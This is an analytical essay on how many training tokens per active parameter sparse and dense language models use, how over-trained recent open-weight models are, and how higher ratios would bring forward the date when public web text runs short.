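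The performance model may also overestimate how much sparsity lowers efficiency. In the validation runs, the team compared a model with 96.6% of its parameters idle with one that had 88.9% idle. The sparser model was predicted to run at 60% of the other's efficiency, but it ran at 84%. By the square-root rule, the lost compute would reduce the number of training tokens by about 8% instead of the predicted 23%. With a smaller efficiency loss, the best design would probably be somewhat sparser than the one the search found.

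Better software could push it further. Amazon used a fairly basic version of its training software, without several newer methods for moving tokens between experts, and the team says that improvements to the software could change the best design. Machines with more chips on a fast internal network would also help, because more experts could exchange tokens without using slower connections.

If the best sparsity stays in Amazon's range of 91.5% to 96.3%, the exponent of −0.34 implies that a sparse model needs about 2.3 to 3.0 times as many tokens as a dense one, before the small reduction from the combined term. A larger budget alone would not raise that factor, but lower communication overhead and more memory could raise it at any budget.

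## How many tokens per active parameter do released models use?

Scaling experiments suggest that a large sparse model should train on roughly 100 tokens per active parameter, though the fits vary widely. Developers who publish their figures use more than that, and the sparse models in the table trained on between 135 and 10,000 tokens per active parameter.

Most figures up to July 2025 come from Epoch AI's dataset of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The figures for Moonlight come from Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight*. The later rows come from three developers' reports: *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Parameters are in billions, tokens are in trillions, and compute is 6ND.

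| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | Apr 2024 | 70 | 70 | 15 | 214 | 6.3×10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 3.8×10²⁵ |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | Sep 2024 | 73 | 73 | 18 | 248 | 7.9×10²⁴ |
| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | Nov 2024 | 390 | 52 | 7 | 135 | 2.2×10²⁴ |
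| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 670 | 37 | 14.8 | 400 | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| Moonlight (Moonshot AI) | Feb 2025 | 15 | 2.24 | 5.7 | 2,540 | 7.7×10²² |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 484 | 3.0×10²⁴ |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | Jul 2025 | 32 | 32 | 14 | 438 | 2.7×10²⁴ |
| Trinity Nano (Arcee AI) | Feb 2026 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 6.0×10²² |
| Trinity Mini (Arcee AI) | Feb 2026 | 26 | 3 | 10 | 3,300 | 1.8×10²³ |
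| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | Feb 2026 | 400 | 13 | 17 | 1,310 | 1.3×10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Jun 2026 | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2,460 | 2.5×10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Jun 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 673 | 9.7×10²⁴ |
| AliceAI-Foundation | Nov 2026 | 80 | 3 | 17.5 | 5,800 | 3.2×10²³ |

This sample lacks several major open families, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and gpt-oss, so it can show the range of ratios in use but not an average.

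The ratios vary much more than the token counts. The highest ratio is about 260 times the lowest, while the largest token count is six times the smallest. AliceAI-Foundation's ratio is 24 times that of Qwen2.5-72B, although it trained on slightly fewer tokens.

Developers often train several sizes of model on the same amount of text, so differences in the ratio within a family mostly reflect model size. Meta trained both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which gives ratios of 286 and 29 tokens per parameter. Arcee AI trained Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini on 10 trillion tokens each. Because a developer can use the same text for every model in a family, the amount it has to collect depends on the largest token count, not on the ratio its smallest model reaches.

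### What the counts include

A token count measures how much data a model processed during training, which may include repeated data. Meta trained the original LLaMA-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, sampling some sources more than once. Epoch AI calculated that a single pass would have been about 1.34 trillion. CodeT5+, a model for computer code, went through its 51.5 billion tokens about 11 times. Epoch lists exactly one pass for most newer models, but this is sometimes an assumption, as Epoch says in its note on Qwen-72B. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on 8 trillion tokens and then 1 trillion more, and Epoch could not tell whether the last trillion was new.

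The counts also mix kinds of data. Databricks trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens that included code. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training the Kimi K2 base model on another 15 trillion tokens, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reports included both text and multimodal files. Adding the two stages gives 30.5 trillion tokens, or about 950 per active parameter, though some tokens in the second stage may repeat data from the first.

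Synthetic text, which language models write or rewrite, is harder to separate out. The web page *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) has a column for synthetic text in open-weight models released since January 2024, but the entry for DBRX is still to be determined. Synthetic tokens add to the training count without requiring more human-written text, so a developer that relies on them heavily can reach a high ratio of tokens to active parameters with a smaller human-written collection.

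Later training stages add less to the token count. After 17.5 trillion tokens of general pre-training, AliceAI-Foundation went through two stages to lengthen the text it can read at once, using 50 billion and 240 billion tokens, and a reasoning stage using 280 billion. Including all three raises its token count by 3%.

The number of active parameters also depends on counting rules. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a sparse model with 31.7 billion total parameters. Under NVIDIA's convention, which leaves out the input embeddings, 3.31 billion are active. The input embeddings are the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and looking up a row takes no multiplication. Including them raises the active count to 3.75 billion, which would lower the ratio of tokens to active parameters by 12%. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists two activated counts for one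 model, 8 and 16 billion, so the choice between them could change its ratio by a factor of two.

Dividing training tokens by total parameters instead of active ones gives much lower ratios for mixture-of-experts models. The synthetic-data tracker uses this method, so its ratio for DBRX is 91 instead of 333. The same calculation gives 15.5 for Kimi K2 and 21 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, close to Chinchilla's 20. These ratios would indicate that both models are roughly compute-optimal only if an inactive parameter were worth as much as an active one.

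### Two models with 32 billion active parameters

Kimi K2 and EXAONE 4.0 32B, released four days apart in July 2025, each use 32 billion parameters per token. K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and EXAONE on 14 trillion, which is 484 and 438 tokens per active parameter. These similar ratios have different causes, because EXAONE is dense and K2 is sparse. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the model's total as 1 trillion parameters, and each token goes to 8 of its 384 experts.

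EXAONE's ratio is 22 times the dense optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, and all of that increase is over-training. K2's ratio is 24 times the dense optimum, but part of the increase comes from sparsity, so its over-training factor is its ratio divided by the sparse optimum.

The fits described earlier compare the optimal token counts of sparse and dense models at equal compute. At fixed compute, the ratio of tokens to active parameters, r = 6D²/C, grows with the square of the token count, so a fit that gives the sparse model 2.1 times as many tokens makes its optimal ratio 4.4 times as high. If the dense optimum is 20 tokens per parameter, the sparse optimum is 88, and K2, at 484, is over-trained by a factor of 5.5.

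Moonshot AI made another estimate from its own experiments, which held the number of active experts fixed and varied the total. *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese-language commentary on the K2 report, relays the results. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model using 1 in 48 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than one using 1 in 8, 1.39 times less than one using 1 in 16, and 1.15 times less than one using 1 in 32.

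These figures compare sparse models only with one another, so comparing K2 with a dense model requires a baseline. Multiplying Nesov's compute multiplier of 3 at 1:8 sparsity by 1.69 gives about 5 for K2's design. With equal exponents, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises by the same factor.

The table applies each estimate to K2. For the three fits that depend on compute, it uses their values at 10²⁴ FLOPs, a third of K2's training compute.

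| Estimate | Sparse design | Best ratio relative to dense | Best tokens per active parameter, if dense is 20 | K2's over-training factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1 of 32 experts | 0.8× | 16 | 30 |
| Abnar and colleagues, equation | 1 of 32 experts | 2.3× | 45 | 11 |
| Tian and colleagues | 4 of 64 experts, plus a shared one | 4.4× | 88 | 5.5 |
| Moonshot AI, starting from Nesov's 1:8 figure | 8 of 384 experts | 5.1× | 101 | 4.8 |
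| Nesov, from Apple's plots | 1 of 32 experts | 6× | 120 | 4.0 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 95% of parameters idle | 6.3× | 125 | 3.9 |

In four of the six estimates, sparsity accounts for a factor of 4 to 7 in K2's 24-fold excess over the dense ratio, which leaves a factor of 4 to 6 for over-training. On those estimates, each contributes a factor of roughly 5.

The difference between the two models matters most at equal loss. With both exponents of the scaling law set to 0.35, a dense model over-trained by a factor of 22 uses about 7 times as much text and 2.2 times as much compute as the compute-optimal dense model with the same loss. For EXAONE, that model would have about 100 billion parameters and be trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

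K2 was over-trained by a factor of 5. Compared with a compute-optimal sparse model with the same loss, it used about 2.5 times as much text and about 25% more compute. The extra text comes from over-training, not from sparsity. The equivalent dense model would have about 310 billion parameters and train on 6 trillion tokens. These comparisons are illustrations from a simplified scaling law, and neither developer trained such a model.

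### How firm is the split?

The dense optimum could be anywhere from 5 to 40 tokens per parameter, which would put EXAONE's over-training factor between 11 and 88. Combining the same range of optima with the estimates in the table would put K2's factor anywhere from 2 to 120.

K2 looks more heavily over-trained when we use each fit's own optimal token count instead of scaling up from 20 tokens per parameter. At K2's budget of 3×10²⁴ FLOPs, the optimum for the sparse design is about 1.1 trillion tokens under the fit of Ludziejewski and colleagues, 3.7 trillion under Amazon's, and 3 to 5.4 trillion under Tian's. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion. Squaring the ratio of K2's tokens to each optimum gives over-training factors of about 200, 18, and 8 to 26. These are higher than the factors scaled up from 20 because, at this budget, the fits also put the dense optimum below 20 tokens per parameter.

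K2 is also sparser than the design used for Amazon's estimate in the table, with 3.2% of its parameters active rather than 5%. Adjusting for this with Amazon's exponent would raise the sparse optimum from 125 to about 170 tokens per active parameter and lower K2's over-training factor from 3.9 to 2.9. If idle parameters were worth as much as active ones and the exponents were equal, the optimum would be about 625 and K2 would be slightly under-trained. Moonshot AI's results are evidence against idle parameters being worth that much, because a sixfold larger pool of experts, from 1:8 to 1:48, cut compute by a factor of only 1.69. The results also suggest smaller returns from sparsity than Nesov's reading of the Apple plots. Going from 1:8 to 1:32 saved a factor of about 1.5 in Moonshot's experiments and about 2 in Apple's.

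All of these estimates extrapolate far beyond their data. For example, the runs by Sarkar and colleagues stopped at a seventh of K2's ratio. Still, every fit puts K2 past its sparse optimum. I estimate that it is past by a factor of about 5, with a plausible range of 3 to 30.

Over-training accounts for more of the ratio in smaller models. If we assume an optimum of 100 tokens per active parameter for all sparse models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is over-trained by a factor of 7, Trinity Large by 13, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 25 and AliceAI-Foundation by 58. These factors are rough because the models' designs differ, but sparsity alone could not plausibly explain a ratio of several thousand.

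A high ratio also doesn't show that a model needed all that text. OLMoE, an open sparse model, has 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, according to *MELINOE* (2026), and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. *EMO* (2026) trained a newer baseline, with 1 billion active parameters out of 14 billion, on 1 trillion tokens from the same collection, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. This baseline consistently outperformed OLMoE with about a fifth of the tokens. *EMO* credits a shared expert and changes to how the model normalises its internal values. The baseline also has twice as many total parameters, which probably helped.

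### How the ratio has changed

Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman reported on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in August 2025 that tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had reached about 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. That ratio is for dense models, so using it for sparse models overstates their over-training.

In 2022, BLOOM trained on about 2 tokens per parameter and GLM-130B on 3, well below Chinchilla's 20, so some of the early growth in this ratio came from developers correcting under-trained models. A few token counts in Epoch AI's data are inferred. The 29 trillion tokens listed for Mistral Large 2 match Epoch's compute estimate divided by six times the parameter count, and the dataset-size column for that model is empty. Epoch marks its 6.2 trillion for xAI's Grok-1 as speculative, while the *synthetic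 pretraining tracker* lists that model's tokens as undisclosed.

Until late 2024, the ratio rose largely because developers trained models of the same size on more text. Alibaba trained the Qwen model of about 72 billion parameters that it released in November 2023 on 3 trillion tokens, then used 7 trillion for the June 2024 version and 18 trillion for the September 2024 version. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 model of the same size on 15 trillion. LG made a similar change somewhat later, from 6.5 trillion tokens for EXAONE 3.5 32B to 14 trillion for EXAONE 4.0 32B.

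Token counts have grown more slowly since then. The largest count in the table rose from 18 trillion in September 2024 to 33 trillion in June 2026, or about 1.4-fold a year. Two of the developers with 2026 models used no more than 17.5 trillion. Much of the recent rise in tokens per active parameter comes from smaller active sizes. From DeepSeek's V3 to V4-Pro, tokens rose 2.2-fold and active parameters 1.3-fold, so the ratio rose only 1.7-fold in about 18 months, compared with 5.5-fold under Epoch's trend. V4-Flash exceeded the trend, with six times V3's ratio, partly because it has about a third of V3's active parameters.

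Epoch AI estimates that training datasets for language models grow 3.7-fold a year. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) republishes Epoch's series, which counts unique data points, but lists its last update as March 2025, so it can't show whether growth continued into 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, tracks training compute but has no trend for dataset size.

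The older growth rates are consistent with one another. Epoch estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If tokens grow 3.7-fold a year, the ratio r = 6D²/C grows 3.7²/5, or 2.7-fold, a year, close to the 3.1-fold growth measured in open-weight models. The samples and periods differ, so the agreement is only rough. If tokens grew 1.4-fold a year and compute grew fivefold, the ratio would fall by about 60% a year.

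That fall hasn't happened among the models in the table because their training compute hasn't grown as fast as compute at the frontier. Llama 3 405B, from 2024, is still the largest run, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a quarter as much compute. A developer with a roughly constant compute budget can raise the ratio by using fewer active parameters per token, but one that multiplies its budget every year has to find much more text to keep the ratio the same.

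### The largest runs are missing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the parameter counts or training tokens of their leading models. The table therefore covers only developers that publish these figures, and may not represent the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOPs. That is 13 times the compute of Llama 3 405B and 50 times that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

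We can infer almost nothing about a model's tokens per active parameter from its training compute alone. The next table shows three ways to use 5×10²⁶ FLOPs, assuming all of it went into pre-training. None of them is an estimate for Grok 4.

| Assumption | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token count as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 2.5 trillion | 33 trillion |
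| Sparse optimum of 100 | 100 | 910 billion | 91 trillion |
| Same ratio as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 673 | 350 billion | 240 trillion |

Active parameter counts have begun to rise again, even among open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, more than three times K2's active count. To match K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, K3 would need about 50 trillion training tokens, roughly 50% more than the 33 trillion DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. With 33 trillion tokens, K3's ratio would be about 320.

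## How much earlier would text data run short?

The largest training sets that developers have disclosed hold about 40 trillion tokens. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the public web holds about 300 trillion usable tokens. On the trends of the time, they expected a single training run to need all of them between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Their main forecast assumes compute-optimal training at 20 tokens per parameter. A higher ratio brings the date forward, but by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, sparsity brings the date forward by about one year, and 100-fold over-training by about three.

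### What the 300 trillion tokens include

The estimate starts with the number of pages in Google's index. Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words, from common to rare, and compared the share of pages containing each word in a large web sample with the number of results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in 100 and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

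An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When the team simulated the uncertainty in all three numbers, the median was 510 trillion and the 95% interval ran from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. By the same method, Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open web datasets, holds about 130 trillion of these tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* cites 240 trillion for Common Crawl, which is within the team's interval of 100 to 260 trillion.

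Much of this text is too poor to train on. The team assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it after removing duplicates. The low end comes from an experiment in which models did best when trained on a tenth of the original text. Adding the rest was no better than repeating the best tenth.

The last adjustment is for repetition, because a model can train on the same text several times and still learn from it. An earlier study estimated that repetition could add at most 3 to 15 times the original data. Villalobos and colleagues cap the factor at 5, since reaching 15 would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient. Epoch AI, where the team works, gives the adjustment as a factor of 2 to 5.

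If we take the middle of each range, filtering cuts 510 trillion tokens to about 100 trillion, and using each of those about three times brings the total to about 300 trillion. This total is the headline figure, and its 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

As a rough check, the team estimated how much text internet users write and got 3,100 trillion tokens. This is an upper limit because it includes text on closed platforms that search engines can't reach. Language is another source of error, since about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one survey puts the English share of the web at 20%. If the survey is right and Common Crawl under-represents other languages, the true total could be up to 2.25 times as large.

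The change in the estimate over time is a better guide to its uncertainty than the formal interval. In 2022, Epoch AI put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Although the web had hardly changed, its 2024 estimate was 30 times larger, mainly because new experiments showed that well-filtered web pages can match books and papers, and that repetition does little harm at first. Epoch AI's dashboard of AI trends, updated in November 2026, has no entry for the stock of text, and the 2024 figure appears to be its latest.

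### The forecast for demand

Villalobos and colleagues compare the stock of text with two equally weighted projections of dataset size. The first starts at 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which datasets grew across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The second projects the compute of the largest training run and converts it into tokens with D = √(20C/6), the square-root formula with r set to 20. They expect limits on money, power and chip production to slow growth in the second projection after about 2030.

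Assuming the stock of text grows by 0 to 10% a year, it would reach about 400 trillion tokens by 2028. A compute-optimal dense model trained with about 5×10²⁸ FLOPs would need that much text.

Disclosed token counts have been both above and below the historical trend. Extending that trend from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 gives 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 4 Scout used 40 trillion, both above the trend for 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion, well below the trend for 2026.

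### A model of why developers over-train

Villalobos and colleagues leave over-training out of their main forecast and treat it in separate scenarios. If developers over-train their largest models by a factor of 5, Epoch AI expects a single training run to use the full stock by 2027, or by 2025 if the factor is 100.

The factors come from a simple model of a developer that wants the highest profit from a fixed compute budget. The developer chooses the model size N, the training tokens D, and a price P for each token that it serves. The number of tokens it sells is

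I = I₀ × L^(−q) × P^(−h)

L is the part of the loss that more parameters or data could remove, q measures how strongly demand responds to quality, and h measures how strongly demand responds to price. With P in units of the price of one FLOP, the profit is I(P − 2N) − 6ND. The total compute for training and serving, 6ND + 2NI, has to fit the budget.

When h is 1, customers spend the same total amount at any price. When h is 2, halving the price makes them buy four times as many tokens, which doubles revenue. The second market favours a small model trained on a lot of text, because it can serve tokens cheaply. The team considers values of q of about 7 or more, because at lower values profit would not rise with training compute.

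With q = 7 and h = 1.1, the team found that the best policy was close to compute-optimal. With q = 7 and h = 2, the best policy was to over-train by a factor of about 5. With q = 10 and h = 2.4, the factor grew with compute and reached about 100 at 5×10²⁵ FLOPs.

The published equations don't reproduce the last of these results. Their solution satisfies

(αA/N^α − βB/D^β) / L = (h − 1)/q

If the right-hand side is zero, this is the ordinary compute-optimal condition, and larger values mean more over-training. The right-hand side is 0.143 in the team's second case and 0.140 in the third, so the two should be over-trained to nearly the same degree. With Epoch's refitted constants for the Chinchilla law, the factor is about 11 in both cases and doesn't change with compute. Either the team's calculation included something the equations omit, or it contains an error. The 100x scenario still shows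 what would happen at that ratio, but the model gives little reason to expect it.

A newer model of the same decision rules out over-training by assumption. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, describe a monopolist that pays for training and serving but gets its training data free. They define quality as the smaller of two terms, one that grows with parameters and one that grows with tokens. Tokens beyond a fixed ratio to parameters therefore add nothing to quality, so the developer never trains on them, however heavily customers use the model. Under the Chinchilla law, extra text can partly replace parameters, which makes over-training worthwhile.

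Hao and Merrill's model is more useful for showing what happens when the supply of text stops growing. For a fixed amount of text D, the most profitable training budget in dollars is proportional to D²/E, where E is the number of FLOPs that a dollar buys. The compute is therefore proportional to D² and stops growing when the text does. After that, cheaper chips make the training run less expensive but not larger.

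### Did the stock run out in 2025?

No disclosed training run came close to using 300 trillion tokens in 2025. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion is 13% of the stock.

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the scenario failed because nobody over-trained a model by a factor of 100 in a run as large as Grok 4's. There was enough compute to do so. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOPs, and a run of that size at 2,000 tokens per active parameter, or 100 times the dense optimum, would need 410 trillion tokens.

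Villalobos and colleagues anticipated this when they chose compute-optimal training for their main forecast. They pointed out that developers over-train their largest models less, because the extra training compute costs more at that scale. In the Llama 3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model is over-trained by a factor of nearly 100, the 70-billion by about 10 and the 405-billion by about 2.

### From a ratio to a date

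Data bind when a planned run calls for more tokens than the stock holds. Let S stand for the stock, and r for tokens per active parameter. A run with compute C calls for √(rC/6) tokens, and setting this equal to S gives the compute at which data start to bind:

C = 6S²/r

Multiplying r by k divides this threshold by k. If the compute of the largest runs grows g-fold a year, they reach the lower threshold earlier by

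log k / log g years

The stock cancels out of this second formula, so as long as compute grows at a steady rate, an error in the 300 trillion estimate would move every date without changing the gaps between them.

The dates in the table assume a stock of 300 trillion tokens of text and frontier training compute that keeps growing fivefold a year, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for that growth.

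| Tokens per active parameter | Example | Compute at which data bind (FLOPs) | Date on the fivefold trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Compute-optimal dense model | 2.7×10²⁸ | January 2028 |
| 60 | Compute-optimal sparse model with m = 3 | 9×10²⁷ | Spring 2027 |
| 120 | Compute-optimal sparse model with m = 6 | 4.5×10²⁷ | Late 2026 |
| 400 | Typical recent open-weight model | 1.35×10²⁷ | Early 2026 |
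| 2,000 | Dense model over-trained by a factor of 100 | 2.7×10²⁶ | Early 2025 |

The months are less certain than they look because they assume that all of Grok 4's compute went into pre-training. If only half of it did, every date would be about five months later. The estimates also assume that some developer has kept to the trend since Grok 4, although Epoch lists no larger run. The early-2026 date in the fourth row is when a developer on the trend would have needed 300 trillion tokens to train its largest model at the ratio common among much smaller ones, but it does not mean that a shortage has begun.

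The next table gives the number of years by which a higher ratio brings the shortage forward, at several rates of compute growth.

| Increase in tokens per active parameter | 5× a year | 3.55× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 6× | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 20× | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 100× | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 13.7 |

The scaling experiments roughly suggest that sparse models need about twice as many tokens as dense ones at equal compute. If so, they use four times as many tokens per active parameter, and the shortage comes 0.9 years earlier. Near the data they were fitted to, the fits gave a range of 1.5 to 2.6 times as many tokens, which would bring the shortage forward by 0.5 to 1.2 years. If the largest runs used Kimi K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters, which is 24 times the dense optimum, text data would run short two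 years earlier than with compute-optimal dense models.

Training compute may grow more slowly in the future for several reasons. Epoch AI attributes about a third of its growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer at the same pace, and expects that growth could slow after 2027. Without that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, growth would fall from 5× a year to 2.9×. Leading developers have also grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI argues that as this share approaches its limit, their growth will depend more on total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI.

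Hao and Merrill's model suggests an even lower rate. Under their middle assumption about demand, the most profitable number of tokens grows roughly in line with the FLOPs that a dollar buys, which Epoch estimates have grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Parameters grow at the same rate, so compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year. Actual spending has grown faster than that. Hao and Merrill find that such growth can maximize profit only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

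Slower growth delays the shortage for every design, and the delay is longest for designs that would run short latest. With growth of 2.5× a year, a compute-optimal dense model would run short in late 2029 instead of January 2028, and a sparse model at 120 tokens per active parameter would run short in late 2027 instead of late 2026. The gap between them grows from 1.1 years to 2 years.

Growth in the stock of text has a similar effect. If compute grows fivefold a year and the web adds 10% more usable text each year, a sixfold higher ratio brings the shortage forward by 1.3 years, compared with 1.1 years if the stock is fixed. The difference is small because compute is growing fast. If compute grew only 1.4× a year, demand for tokens would grow by only 18% a year, and the same growth in text would more than double the number of years by which the higher ratio brings the shortage forward.

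### How these dates compare with Epoch's

The formula appears to reproduce Epoch's scenarios. Over-training by a factor of 5 should bring the shortage forward by 1.0 years, and over-training by a factor of 100 should bring it forward by 2.9 years. Epoch's dates for these scenarios are 2027 and 2025 respectively, one and three years earlier than its main forecast of 2028.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the scenarios use only the compute-based projection, while the 2028 date also draws on the historical trend. Epoch AI says that the stock would run out between 2025 and 2030 under its three profit-maximising policies. Two of them give 2025 and 2027, which leaves 2030 for the one that is close to compute-optimal. On the compute-based projection alone, then, over-training by a factor of 5 brings the date forward by three years, and over-training by a factor of 100 brings it forward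 by five.

Those longer gaps imply that Epoch's projected compute grows about 4.5-fold a year between 2025 and 2027 but only 1.7-fold a year between 2027 and 2030. Rounding to whole years makes both rates imprecise, but Epoch built a slowdown like this into its projection. The formula with a constant rate of 5 fits the next year or two better than the years around 2030.

Villalobos and colleagues also give 6×10²⁷ FLOPs as the training compute at which data becomes the limiting factor with 5x over-training. The formula gives 1×10²⁸ FLOPs for the 400 trillion tokens in their main forecast, and their lower figure corresponds to a stock of about 320 trillion tokens. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the difference shifts the date by only about four months.

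### Nesov's projection for sparse models

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov combines the higher ratios of sparse models with a forecast of how much compute developers can afford. He estimates that the computing speed of frontier training systems grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Each year, chips became about 1.4 times cheaper per FLOP and spending on a single system rose 2.35-fold. If those trends continued, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he doesn't expect unless AI becomes far more valuable. After that, computing speed would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, as chips get cheaper.

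He starts from Meta's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter for dense models. His readings of the Apple experiments then give 120 tokens per active parameter at 1:8 sparsity and 240 at 1:32.

| Run | FLOPs | Tokens at 1:8 sparsity | Tokens at 1:32 sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4×10²⁷ | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 2028–2029 | 5×10²⁸ | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The 1:8 figure for 2028–2029 follows from his ratio, and the other three figures are his own. He compares them with the datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens that developers disclosed in 2025. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens make 200 trillion, half of what the sparser 2026 model would need. By 2028, developers would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, and he doubts this would work well.

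Nesov's argument therefore contains two dates. With his ratio of 240 and Epoch's estimate of the stock, data become the limiting factor at 2.25×10²⁷ FLOPs, which his compute trend reaches in 2026. The shortage around 2028 is a later and more severe stage, when even repeating the data many times no longer provides enough tokens.

In a separate estimate for the same 5×10²⁸ FLOPs, Nesov raised the ratio to about 700 tokens per active parameter. The model would have 110 trillion parameters, 3.5 trillion of them active, and would train on 2,500 trillion tokens, perhaps 80 trillion tokens repeated 30 times. The figure of 700 allows for sparsity, for a rise in the best ratio with compute, and for the lower value of repeated text. The adjustment for repeated text applies only after new text has run short, so using 700 in the threshold formula would give too early a date for the shortage.

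Starting from the usual 20 tokens per parameter, instead of Meta's doubtful 40, gives 120 tokens per active parameter at 1:32 sparsity and doubles the compute at which data run short. If sparsity also multiplies the ratio by 4 instead of 6, the ratio falls to 80, a third of his 240, and data run short about ten months later on his compute trend.

He has since also reduced his compute estimates for the largest runs, to 1.3×10²⁷ FLOPs in 2026 and 6×10²⁷ in 2027. He assumes that developers can collect up to 200 trillion unique tokens, about half of them text. At 1:8 sparsity, the 2026 model would need 160 trillion tokens and the 2027 model 350 trillion, so the shortage begins in 2027. His 100 trillion tokens of text match the unique text in Epoch's stock before repetition.

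### Which input matters most?

The stock of text affects the date most because the threshold depends on the square of the stock. If training compute grows fivefold a year, doubling the stock raises the threshold fourfold and delays the shortage by 0.9 years. Halving the number of tokens per active parameter delays it by only 0.4 years.

The next table changes one input at a time from a central case with a stock of 300 trillion tokens, 100 tokens per active parameter and fivefold growth from Grok 4. In the central case, data become the limiting factor at 5.4×10²⁷ FLOPs, around the start of 2027.

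| Input | Value that brings the shortage forward | Date | Value that delays it | Date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 100 trillion | August 2025 | 1,000 trillion | Mid-2028 | 2.9 years |
| Tokens per active parameter | 400 | Early 2026 | 20 | January 2028 | 1.9 years |
| Compute growth | 6× a year | Late 2026 | 2.5× a year | Early 2028 | 1.3 years |

Epoch's uncertainty about the stock thus affects the date more than the difference between a compute-optimal dense model and a typical recent open-weight one. The low estimate of the stock is close to what remains if developers use each token only once. Combining the values that bring the shortage forward, even with growth at 5×, gives a date in 2024, before the training run that the calculation starts from. Combining all three values that delay the shortage gives mid-2032. That is as late as the end of Epoch's original range,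 despite two more years of evidence on compute.

Private text could increase the stock further. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around 1,000 trillion tokens and that messaging apps hold about as many. Adding these to a high estimate for the indexed web would bring the stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens before filtering and delay the shortage by about a year and a half. The formula gives a similar delay, since tripling the stock raises the threshold ninefold, and a ninefold increase takes 1.4 years at the fivefold trend. The team doubts that developers will get much of this text. Training on private messages would violate users' privacy, competing companies hold the text, and social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages.

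The growth rate matters more when the threshold is further away. At 400 tokens per active parameter, the largest known run is within a factor of three of the threshold, and slowing growth from 5× to 2.5× a year delays the shortage by less than six months. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run is a factor of 54 below the threshold, and the same slowdown delays the shortage by almost two years.

### If the aim is a given loss

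These dates all apply to developers who spend all of a growing budget, whatever design they choose. They are a misleading guide to how good models can become before text runs short, because designs that use up the stock of text at the same compute can reach very different losses.

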